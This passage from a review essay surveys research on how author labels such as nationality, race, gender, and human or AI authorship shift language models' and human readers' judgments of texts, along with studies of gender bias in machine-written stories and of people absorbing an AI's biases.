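The estimates from the human-written texts are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Claude runs from 9.5% to 87.7%), but the larger set gives similar and much more precise estimates. For Claude, more than 80% of the variation due to labels depended on the text. A label's average effect on Claude's scores is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the score of a particular text.

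Most of the filenames in these calculations included an AI model's name or no author's name, so the shares describe labels in general and could differ for names that suggest race or gender. The second experiment added a woman's name, Catherine, but the published comparisons pool its results with those for Sergey and Chen. All the texts were nonfiction (academic pieces, essays and reports), although one essay was about H. P. Lovecraft's invented gods.

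If the same is true of stories, researchers who use only one text can easily mistake a reaction to that text for a general preference. For example, Qwen's preference for women in the news experiment might have disappeared or reversed with another article.

A few tenths of a point can matter in a competition. All scores for the four documents were between 2.5 and 6.8, so the models used less than half of the scale. Claude's average score for the same document varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, which is 44% of the gap between the documents it rated highest and lowest. An effect that large could easily change the order of two entries of similar quality.

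### When the label changes what the text means

An author's stated nationality can affect models' ratings far more than any name did in Popov's study, at least for political opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, including lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person", "a person from China" or "a person from the USA".

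Across all topics combined, the Chinese label lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop, 6.18 percentage points compared with no label, was in DeepSeek's Reasoner, itself a Chinese model. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64, while Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not significant. On environmental topics, the label had no visible effect. On the war in Gaza, the effect reversed slightly, and DeepSeek agreed 1.17 points more with statements labelled as Chinese.

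One of DeepSeek's explanations suggests why the author label affected its ratings. The model rated its agreement with a statement favouring Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China", on the grounds that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare likewise fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labelled American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models assume people share their government's position and mark down statements that don't match it, rather than being hostile to a nationality. Unlike the story judges, these models openly cited the author label.

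Agreement differs from literary quality, since a judge can admire an essay's prose while rejecting its argument. But judges of fiction may react similarly to an author's name if they consider whether the story suits its supposed author. A first-person story about emigrating from China might be rated higher under a Chinese author's name because it seems authentic, while a story about a Texas rodeo might be rated lower. Readers in Dean's experiment, described earlier, did something like this when they rated an emotional excerpt higher under a woman's name. Such gains and losses could cancel across a varied set of stories, leaving an average effect near zero, like those on LitBench. Marioriyad and colleagues do not report their results by subject, so their study can't show whether this happened.

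### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement probably arises because "uneducated" comes close to describing writing ability, while "Black" and "female" do not. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found a similar ranking of labels when GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten scientific papers under different names and universities. The university had the largest effect, with papers attributed to less prestigious ones getting lower quality scores in every field. The effects of gender and race were smaller and less consistent.

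They suggest that alignment training has taught models to avoid treating people differently by race or gender, but has not addressed status. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Women lost more than men did from being at a less prestigious university, which is another effect that an average would obscure.

Models may also react differently to a stated identity than to one they have to infer. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that names associated with Black people, when placed inside texts, changed how 19 models classified those texts, in ways that matched racial stereotypes. A line announcing that an author is Black may lead a model to avoid stereotyped judgments in a way that a character called Malik does not. If so, models that judge stories neutrally under explicit labels may still show bias when characters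 or settings suggest a group.

The form of the question also matters, though researchers dispute how much. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models assessing appeals for charitable aid favoured ethnic minorities when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It found no reversal, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

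The closest they came was in hiring, where applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale. The differences in the poetry experiment on students were about as small, but favored white names. Being listed first had an effect at least as large as any group's name.

The result can depend on whether the judge may declare a tie. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked them all equal every time and usually identified the exercise as a test of fairness. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of CVs, seven of nine models called at least 94% of comparisons a tie when they could. When they had to choose, they mostly picked the candidate shown first, and a large gap appeared between ethnic groups. The gap vanished when ties were allowed again.

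The judges in the LitBench test also had to choose between two stories. The stories differed, so the choice was less arbitrary than one between identical CVs, but a label could still decide between two stories that a model would otherwise rate equally. Having the models rate each story separately would have shown whether the labels changed their ratings or only broke ties.

The effect of an author label can also depend on how the text reaches the model. Popov gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the exam answer in three ways, each time comparing a filename that named no author with one that named "Claude". The "Claude" filename raised the score by 0.69 points when the text and filename were part of a prompt sent through an outside service, raised it by 0.01 when another Claude model passed the text on, and lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened the document as an uploaded file. Popov tested only one document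 and one model, but a publisher's software might well present manuscripts differently from a researcher's script.

Finally, a score or a choice can miss ways an author's identity affects a judge's feedback. A model could give two pupils the same mark for the same story but tell only one of them how to improve it. Researchers at Stanford asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by middle-school pupils, then asked again with details such as the writer's race or gender. The models gave more praise when the writer was described as Black, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*. They gave girls more praise and less constructive criticism than boys, according to Women In Academia Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism*.

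## Human and AI authorship: the same texts judged blind and labelled

Labels that state an author's race or gender barely changed models' average verdicts on stories. Labels that credit a human or an AI have a much larger effect on both people and models. These labels carry no demographic information, but Haverals and Martin tested them in the best-matched experiment so far in which people and models judged the same literary texts. Both groups did nearly the same task, and enough readers took part to measure how far the models' preferences mirror people's.

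### One bus journey in thirty styles

The texts come from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull anecdote in 99 ways. A young man on a crowded bus complains that another passenger keeps jostling him, then throws himself into a free seat. Two hours later the narrator sees him again, with a friend who tells him his overcoat needs an extra button.

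Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a science-fiction story and a monologue in Cockney. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the anecdote and a one-line instruction to rewrite it in that style, for example as a haiku. This produced 30 pairs, each with one text by Queneau and one by GPT-4.

Judges read both texts in a pair and chose the one that better matched the style, a narrower question than which text was better. Each of the 556 readers judged five pairs. A third saw no labels, a third saw true labels, and a third saw reversed labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. Thirteen models judged every pair three times in each of the three conditions.

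Reversing the labels makes it possible to measure their effect, because with true labels alone, a preference for Queneau's text could come from either his writing or the label.

### Both groups favoured the human label

| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's text | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The label effect is the share with reversed labels minus the share with true labels:

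readers: 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 points

models: 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 points

On average across the two labelled conditions, readers chose the text labelled as human-written about 57% of the time (an Affinity Bias Score of 0.07), and models chose it 67% of the time (a score of 0.17). When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped race and gender labels on pairs of stories, no model's choices shifted by more than 8 points.

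Compared with blind judging, true labels lowered GPT-4's share of readers' choices by 7.5 points, and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. Among models, the corresponding changes were 19.6 and 14.7 points. Since every labelled pair carried both labels, these figures can't separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human label.

Readers also decided faster with labels, averaging about 90 seconds per pair instead of 116. This suggests that many used the label as a shortcut.

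Other research has found a similar preference in people. In 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found that readers persistently valued creative writing less when they learned that AI had produced it. The preference predates today's language models. Haverals and Martin cite a 1991 experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they were credited to a famous poet instead of a computer program.

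### Do models amplify the human preference?

Haverals and Martin conclude that models share the human preference and amplify it about 2.5 times. Their main evidence is an interaction test of whether the labels changed the odds of choosing GPT-4's text by the same factor for readers and models. The odds are the share of choices for GPT-4's text divided by the share for Queneau's. Reversing the true labels multiplied the odds by 1.75 for readers and by 4.21 for models. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large (χ² = 32.34 with two degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

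The test probably overstates how certain the result is. Each model answered every question three times and often repeated itself, yet the published confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 3,488 model answers were independent. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. All 13 models had a larger label effect than the readers did, and the models' combined effect was larger than the readers' in 26 of the 30 styles.

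A stronger bias against AI may not explain the whole difference. The labels given to the models were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", which contrast a celebrated author with a piece of software. Queneau's name may have more influence on a model trained on a lot of literary criticism than on the readers, 69% of whom had never come across *Exercises in Style*.

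Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on the models with other labels.

| Labels | Models' label effect |
|---|---|
| Queneau and GPT-4 by name | 34.3 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 23.1 points |
| "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 19.6 points |

The paper describes these effects as comparable in size, and the models' preference clearly persists with neutral wording. But it is a third smaller, and the study never tested the neutral wording on people. If readers would still show an effect of 13.7 points without the famous name, the models' preference is 1.7 times as strong as theirs, not 2.5 times. If the readers' effect would also shrink by a third, the ratio remains 2.5.

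The readers' task also differed from the models' in smaller ways. Readers saw Queneau's text labelled "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)", without the words "Human-written". Only the models had to explain each choice. Readers could also skim past a label.

The models' label effect may also depend on whether they recognise the book, since their training data may well include Wright's translation. A model that recognised Queneau's text might disregard a false label, which would shrink its label effect, or give more weight to a true one, which would increase it. Leaving out people who had read or heard of the book changed the human label effect only from 13.7 to 13.4 points, but there is no equivalent check for the models. The nearly even split in the blind condition suggests that recognition alone did not make models prefer the original. Using unpublished texts by human writers would remove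 the problem.

A second study ruled out the possibility that models were reacting to something peculiar about GPT-4's prose. Each of 14 models wrote 30 texts, one per style, for a total of 420, and the models then judged one another's work against Queneau's. They chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a label effect of 25.8 points. No people took part, so the study supports the finding that models have this preference but doesn't show how they compare with readers.

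### Other tasks give other answers

Outside literature, people and models don't always respond to an AI label in the same way. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) reports that in *Label Effects*, by Sun and colleagues (2026), both people and models placed more trust in identical content when its label named a human author. In the news experiment by Cheong and colleagues, a note about AI assistance lowered people's and models' ratings by similar amounts.

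Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that authorship labels had a strong effect on people's ratings and almost none on models'. Their 505 participants rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw only one kind of label, or none. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored 3.35 for logical accuracy when the label credited a human, 2.53 when it credited an AI and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. The models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments.

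Because some participants saw no label, this experiment can distinguish a bonus for the human label from a penalty for the AI label. Fallacious comments with an AI label scored about the same as unlabelled ones, so the human label made people more lenient, rather than the AI label making them harsher.

These models may have resisted the labels, when the judges of Queneau did not, for several reasons. A careful judge can find a fallacy in the text, while judging whether a Cockney accent is convincing is partly a matter of taste. The models were also newer, and they saw one label at a time, whereas a pair labelled "human" and "AI" makes the contrast explicit. Having the same models judge both kinds of text, one at a time and in pairs, could help distinguish these explanations. For now, the claim that models amplify human bias is well supported for these style exercises, but Nahar and colleagues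 have shown that it doesn't hold everywhere.

### One word, praised and then criticised

In the second study by Haverals and Martin, each model judged the same pairs of texts twice, once with true labels and once with reversed ones. The verdict changed in 32.5% of the 5,846 comparisons. The labels also affected the reasons the models gave.

This figure supplies what was missing from the tests of race and gender labels, where a small average shift could have hidden many reversals in opposite directions. If *a* is the percentage of verdicts that moved towards the human label and *b* the percentage that moved away from it, then

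a + b = 32.5

a − b = 25.8

so *a* is about 29 and *b* about 3. Nine out of ten reversals went towards the human label. Unlike a name that helps one story and hurts another, this label almost always pushed in the same direction.

Swapping the labels changed the explanations as well as the verdicts. Queneau's science-fiction version includes invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". With true labels, Claude Sonnet 4 praised these words as a sign of real imagination. With reversed labels, it called them excessive and preferred GPT-4's space shuttles, which it had dismissed as superficial with the true labels.

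To find out how common this was, Haverals and Martin had three models code the arguments in every explanation, after two people had tested the coding scheme on 98 pairs. When a model discussed vocabulary or spelling under both sets of labels, its argument switched to supporting the other text 31% of the time. The rate was 30% for arguments about formal rules, 13% for originality and 9% for clarity. An author label may therefore influence some criteria in a judging rubric much more easily than others, which is also relevant to tests of race and gender.

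GPT-4's version of a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, was plainly worse than the human one because it used the forbidden "e" nine times. Queneau's translator avoided the letter throughout. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was credited to a human. Some models praised it for avoiding the letter. Human readers showed the opposite pattern, choosing it 39% of the time with the true label and 18% with the false one.

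Only 64 readers judged the lipogram in these two conditions, and chance could explain their shift, so the result doesn't establish that people hold to a rule that models relax. For any single style, the readers' label effect has a margin of error of about 25 points. The differences between styles were not much larger than chance would produce, so the experiment can't show whether the label effect in people varies from text to text.

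### Where the models' preference might come from

Haverals and Martin suggest two sources of models' bias towards writing labelled as human. The first is the training text. If it often mentions AI writing alongside criticism, the words "AI-generated" will make a model more likely to write critically. The second is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This may teach it to treat human judgement as the standard and to defer to anything that seems to come from a person.

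The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because all 13 judges were finished models that had learned from both the training text and preference training. Running the same pairs through an early version of a model, trained only to predict text, could separate them. Wang and colleagues used this method with CVs. If the preference comes from the training text, the early version should already have it, whereas preference training would make it appear or grow later. Researchers would first have to check that the early version can judge style at all, for example by testing whether it prefers a lipogram that follows the rule.

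Another test would compare models whose training data ends at different dates. Complaints about AI writing became far more common after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so if these complaints cause the preference, a model trained only on earlier text should have a weaker one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 13 judges, had the largest label effect, which is weak evidence against this explanation because it is only one model.

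If deference to the user causes the preference, telling the model that the user admires AI writing should weaken or reverse it. Praising the AI in the label was not enough to do this, since models still marked down texts attributed to an "award-winning AI".

Howell and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid treating people differently by race or gender, but developers have had much less reason to protect AI authors. This would explain why models can react strongly to the label "AI-generated" and hardly at all to "Black" or "female", but nobody appears to have tested it. Either way, a model's reaction to AI labels is a poor basis for predicting its reaction to demographic ones.

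### Taste without labels

Mirroring can also occur without labels if people and models like the same texts. The blind condition with Queneau's exercises suggests that they often do. Across the 30 styles, the share of readers who chose GPT-4's text and the share of models that did so correlate at about 0.8 (the maximum is 1). Both groups overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's version of a logical analysis, which got 87% of readers' choices and 95% of models'. They also overwhelmingly preferred Queneau's version of a hesitant narrator, where GPT-4's got 3% of readers' choices and none of the models'.

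However, models and readers disagreed widely in some cases. Models chose GPT-4's haiku 92% of the time, and readers chose it 57% of the time. For the telegraphic style, models chose GPT-4's version only 18% of the time, and readers chose it 56% of the time.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found much less agreement between people and a model when they judged full stories. 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated 100 stories by people from a Reddit forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the judges saw who or what had written the stories. They rated eleven qualities from 1 to 5, five of which follow.

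| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Model: human stories | Model: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The model rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, while readers did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. The study concludes that the model had a strong bias towards AI writing that people did not share.

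That conclusion holds better for some qualities than for others. On novelty, the model rated AI stories 0.70 points higher than human ones, while readers rated them 0.15 higher, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those gaps. On overall creativity, the gaps were 0.10 for the model and 0.11 for readers. The model's gap was significant only because it gave nearly every story the top mark, so its ratings hardly varied. Every AI story got a 5, so the model could not have widened the gap by rating them higher. Averaged over all eleven qualities, the model rated AI stories 0.40 points higher and readers rated them 0.14 higher.

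The study calls the model's preference a self-preference, but Llama had not written any of the stories. If the preference is real, it is for a style that AI models share. Some of it may also come from what the stories were about, because the human and AI stories were written from different prompts. Among readers, translation could have narrowed the gap between human and AI stories. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories in Gemini's translation, which may have made those stories sound more like the AI ones.

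The model and the readers also disagreed about which human stories were good, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Some disagreement is unavoidable because each story had only about 2.2 ratings from people. If any two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation of 0.2, even a model that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large panel would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the average of 2.2 ratings.

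The two kinds of judge also seemed to judge creativity by different qualities, so small panels are only part of the explanation. Readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. The model's ratings were most closely related to elaboration (richness of detail) and had no relationship with surprise.

### Readers' votes and individual readers

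In the LitBench test, the best untrained judge picked the more popular of two stories 73% of the time, which falls between these results. To remove easy clues, Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with similar numbers of votes and kept only pairs in which the winning story had been online for less time than the losing one. The longer story had won in 65% of pairs, so they also removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

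Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, DeepSeek-R1 71% and GPT-4.1 70%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 58%, not far above guessing. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't show how well current ones would do.

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit votes can reflect humour, the time of posting and an author's reputation as well as a story's quality. When they read 50 of the pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke.

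A further experiment shows that votes can be a poor guide to individual readers' preferences. Fein and colleagues trained a model on the votes until it picked the winner 78% of the time. The model then ranked 64 new AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the story ranked first with the one ranked last. They chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The stories all came from two closely related models, so they may have been too alike for the ranking to mean much, or the trained model may have learned what gets votes on a particular forum.

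### Experts and ordinary readers

Human preference also depends on who is judging. Fein and colleagues tested their vote-trained model on five collections of mostly machine-written text, based largely on expert writers' judgements and edits. The model picked the preferred version between 47% and 67% of the time, and on four of the five collections it did no better than guessing, or only slightly better. Both the judges and the kind of text had changed, so this is not a clean comparison of experts with ordinary readers. But it does show that a model can learn one audience's taste quite well and still predict another's poorly.

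Haverals and Martin cite an experiment by Porter and Machery in which readers who didn't know the source preferred AI poems to those of acclaimed poets. The computer scientist Ernest Davis responded with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry Is Incompetent and Banal*. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* cites his response as a reason to think human ratings depend on the judges' skill. If Davis is right, readers' approval of AI poems shows that the poems are easy to like, and experienced critics would rank them lower.

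None of the experiments that compare people and models can settle this. The readers of Queneau's exercises were well educated, and 76% regularly read fiction, but they were not critics. The readers of the Reddit stories ranged from professors to people outside universities, but each story had too few ratings to compare these kinds of reader. Kumar and colleagues used three language-processing graduates, whose tastes may match neither group. A model that disagrees with one panel could agree with another.

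### How a difference in taste can look like identity bias

Disagreements about style matter most when the texts for different groups are worded differently, as identity-prompted texts are. Suppose a model writes 100 pairs of stories, one in each pair under a "woman" prompt and the other under a "man" prompt, and the woman-prompted story is more detailed in 65 pairs. A model judge that always picks the more detailed story will choose the woman-prompted one 65% of the time and have an Affinity Bias Score of 0.15. Readers who don't care about detail will split their choices evenly and score zero. The model judge will seem to have a preference for women that people don't share, even though neither it nor the readers responded to gender.

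A shared taste can be just as misleading. If the readers also liked detail, they would appear to share the model's gender preference even if they shared only its preference for detailed stories.

Differences in taste can easily be large enough to do this. On Queneau's telegraphic style, the blind choices of readers and models were 38 points apart, while GPT-4's preference for straight-prompted texts in the study by Kumar and colleagues was only 19 points from an even split. These differences go in both directions from text to text, so much of their effect will cancel out in a large and varied collection, but not if one group's prompt consistently produces longer sentences, gentler endings or more description.

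This gives another possible explanation for the results on very short stories, where people tended to choose straight-prompted texts and models tended to choose queer-prompted ones. People and models may have had opposite attitudes to sexual orientation, or the prompts may have produced two styles that they value differently. Swapping author labels on the same stories would show how much of the disagreement remains when style is held constant.

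## Whether readers notice bias in machine-written stories, and whether they adopt it

Readers can share a model's preferences without noticing them, or notice them and disagree. Most research on whether people notice bias is about the stories models write, not the marks they give. Research on whether people adopt a machine's bias has mostly used other tasks, such as judging faces.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

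*Once Upon a Bias* tests whether models write different bedtime stories for boys and girls. Each prompt named a storyteller (such as a grandmother or a teacher), the country the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. It didn't mention the child's interests. Sixteen models wrote 62,873 usable stories, most between 100 and 200 words long.

The researchers then used published lists to count agency words, which suggest initiative and achievement, and communion words, which suggest warmth and concern for others. The last column of the table compares sons' stories with daughters' after adjusting for the model, storyteller and country.

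| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

To see whether people got the same impression, three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair came from the same model and had the same storyteller and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The reviewers read both in full and scored which one put more emphasis on agency, warmth, ability, work and family life.

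The three raters agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.76 and 0.80 for every quality except work, where it was 0.85 but was based on only 13 pairs. All three were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 who were fluent in English and had a background in engineering, so a more varied panel might agree less.

The reviewers' scores matched the word counts only for communion, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) could be due to chance. Reviewers usually found stories with more words about kindness kinder, but they didn't reliably see more ability in stories with more words about ability. This may be because a writer can make a girl seem clever by having her mend a boat, without using any word on the list.

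The reviewers agreed about which story showed more ability, so they were probably responding to something real that the word lists don't capture. The weak correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that readers missed something. But the paper doesn't report which way the reviewers' scores leaned, so we can't tell whether they found the sons' stories more assertive on the whole, in line with the word counts.

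GPT Astra-6 was a poor substitute for the reviewers. When it scored the same pairs, its chance-corrected agreement with their median scores was between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four qualities with enough data.

### Why one story can't show a difference in frequency

Suppose the hero rescues someone in 60% of the stories a model writes for sons and 40% of those it writes for daughters. A parent whose daughter's story has no rescue has no reason to suspect bias, because 40% of the stories for sons have no rescue either.

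Comparing two stories helps a little. The son's story will be the only one with a rescue in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and the daughter's will be the only one in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the other 48%, both stories have a rescue or neither does. Larger sets are much more informative:

| Stories for each gender | More rescues for sons | Equal | More rescues for daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
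| 10 | 75.5% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Even with ten stories of each kind, a reader would see no slant, or a slant in the wrong direction, about a quarter of the time. A statistical test would need about 95 stories of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These estimates apply only to a reader who already knows to count rescues.

The slant in *Once Upon a Bias* is harder to see. Its totals work out to about 6.0 agency words in a typical story for a daughter and 6.5 for a son. If these words were scattered at random and each daughter's story were paired with a son's, the son's would have more of them in about half the pairs and the daughter's in 39%, with the rest tied. Someone who counted perfectly would need about 380 stories of each kind to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

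Larger slants can also go unnoticed. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 short children's stories from five models. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, about 72% of GPT-4o's gendered words, such as names and titles, were male. Fifty-eight people each rated five stories sampled from the whole collection, but they were asked about writing quality and whether a given trait appeared, not about bias. They could have learned little about bias from five stories anyway, because a model that chose boys and girls equally often as heroes would still produce four or five boys in five stories 19% of the time.

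Some bias is visible in a single text, as in the poems that Kumar and colleagues classed as obvious, and some is visible only across many texts. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, found both kinds in 594 stories about everyday life by Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama. Any reader could object to the phrase in the title, which treats an older woman's eagerness as surprising. When the prompt didn't specify an age, the models also wrote mostly about young adults and hardly ever about middle-aged ones, which a reader couldn't tell from a single story.

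### Choosing the more stereotyped of two texts

People seem able to agree on which text is more stereotyped when asked directly. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write as Indian professionals with different personalities. They call the results stories, but these include lesson plans, reports and letters, so only some are creative writing.

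Three annotators read 100 pairs of texts, half in English and half in Hindi, and chose the text in each pair with more gender stereotyping. The two texts came from prompts with the same occupation and gender, but only one prompt specified a personality, such as narcissistic or agreeable.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| All three annotators agreed | 76% | 82% |
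| Majority chose the text with a personality | 66% | 72% |

Three people choosing at random would all agree only 25% of the time. The preference for the texts with a personality is less certain, because there were only 50 pairs in each language. The 66% for English has a margin of error of about 13 points.

These kappas are much higher than those of the three graduates who picked the best very short story in the 2024 study by the other Kumar and colleagues, whose agreement was close to zero. The texts and readers were different, but the question probably matters too. Readers asked which text is more stereotyped all look for the same feature, while readers asked which is best can judge by different ones, such as plot or prose.

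For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of whether people notice stereotypes when nobody mentions them. The annotators knew what to look for, had a second text to compare, and had to choose one even if they saw no difference. Some may also have reacted to the personality itself. A text by a manipulative boss is more extreme than one by an ordinary boss, and may seem more stereotyped because of that.

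### What 25 ChatGPT users had noticed

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about their use of ChatGPT. Twenty-three of the 25 described some form of bias, though a few knew about it only from friends or websites. One had noticed that ChatGPT wrote about the dresses and grace of female chief executives and the leadership of male ones. Another, with an androgynous name, said ChatGPT kept replacing it with various women's names.

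Many of these examples depend on a comparison or on personal knowledge. The person who mentioned the chief executives had seen descriptions of both men and women, and the one with the androgynous name knew what the name should have been. Most participants said they recognised bias because they knew the subject, and some found subtle bias hard to spot.

The researchers also showed participants stories that GPT-3.5 had written in February 2024 about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person". Participants first read stories on three topics, such as buying a car, and saw only one version of the main character for each. For the last topic, applying for a job, they saw all four versions. The researchers added this comparison after a pilot so that participants could assess bias directly.

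Reactions depended partly on the reader's gender identity. Non-binary and transgender participants often found the stories about non-binary people condescending, and one said the stories reduced a person to a struggle over gender. Many of the women and men also noticed the focus on identity. One man said a story about buying a car was more about being non-binary than about the car. But two other men saw nothing wrong with the stories, and one called the plot perfect.

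Participants were less troubled by the stories about women, although several women disliked how emotional and hesitant the characters were. One woman noticed a pattern across the versions: "For women, it's independence; for non-binary people, it's their identity."

One man said he didn't mind whether ChatGPT made "a person" male or female in a single story, but that an unequal distribution across stories might indicate bias. The researchers had collected 40 stories about "a person", of which 22 used "she", 15 used "he" and three used no gendered pronoun. That split is too close to even to show whether ChatGPT has a preference.

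These interviews can't show how often ordinary readers notice bias, because the researchers recruited people partly for their varied knowledge of bias in language models and then asked them about it for much of an hour. The stories also came from a model that is now very old. Still, the interviews suggest that a panel of readers drawn from one group may miss things that other readers find obvious.

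### Learning an AI's bias from its answers

The clearest evidence that people adopt a machine's bias comes from tasks unrelated to creative writing. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder and half were happier, but the first participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

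Fifty new participants then did the task with the AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also shifted, from "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the AI to 61.4% by the last round. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that group of faces, so they weren't simply copying it. By the end, they had moved about three-quarters of the way to the AI's bias.

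People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased to begin with. The AI's answers also had less influence when participants thought they came from a person. In that case, the share of "more sad" answers rose only from 50.5% to 55.3%.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were moving to the right. One algorithm they worked with overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Their own estimates rose by only two points from their starting level, or about 8% of the algorithm's bias. The biased algorithm influenced participants as much as an accurate one did, but afterwards they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

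The experiment closest to identity bias used pictures. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% of the time after seeing them for a second and a half at a time. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

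So a few brief images were enough to change people's judgements about race and gender immediately afterwards, but Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long the effect lasts. They also point out that learning from an AI can be reasonable if people believe it's better at the task, and people who worked with the accurate dot algorithm became more accurate.

The effect could be larger or smaller for stories. Readers may trust an AI's taste less than its ability to count dots, which would make them less likely to follow its judgment. But a reader who overrates a story will never see a correct answer that reveals the mistake.

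### Writing stories and essays with a model's suggestions

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested how biased word suggestions influence the fiction people write. Their 414 participants each wrote seven very short stories on a phone, starting from openings such as one about a new president's first 100 days. Most had a keyboard that offered up to three possible next words, as ordinary phones do, and the rest wrote without suggestions. For each story, the suggestions either followed a stereotype, for example by making the president a man, or went against it.

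Suggestions that went against a stereotype made people write more stories that went against it, but only for some of the openings. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, stories that followed it remained more common for every opening. People also rejected these suggestions more often than ones that fitted the stereotype.

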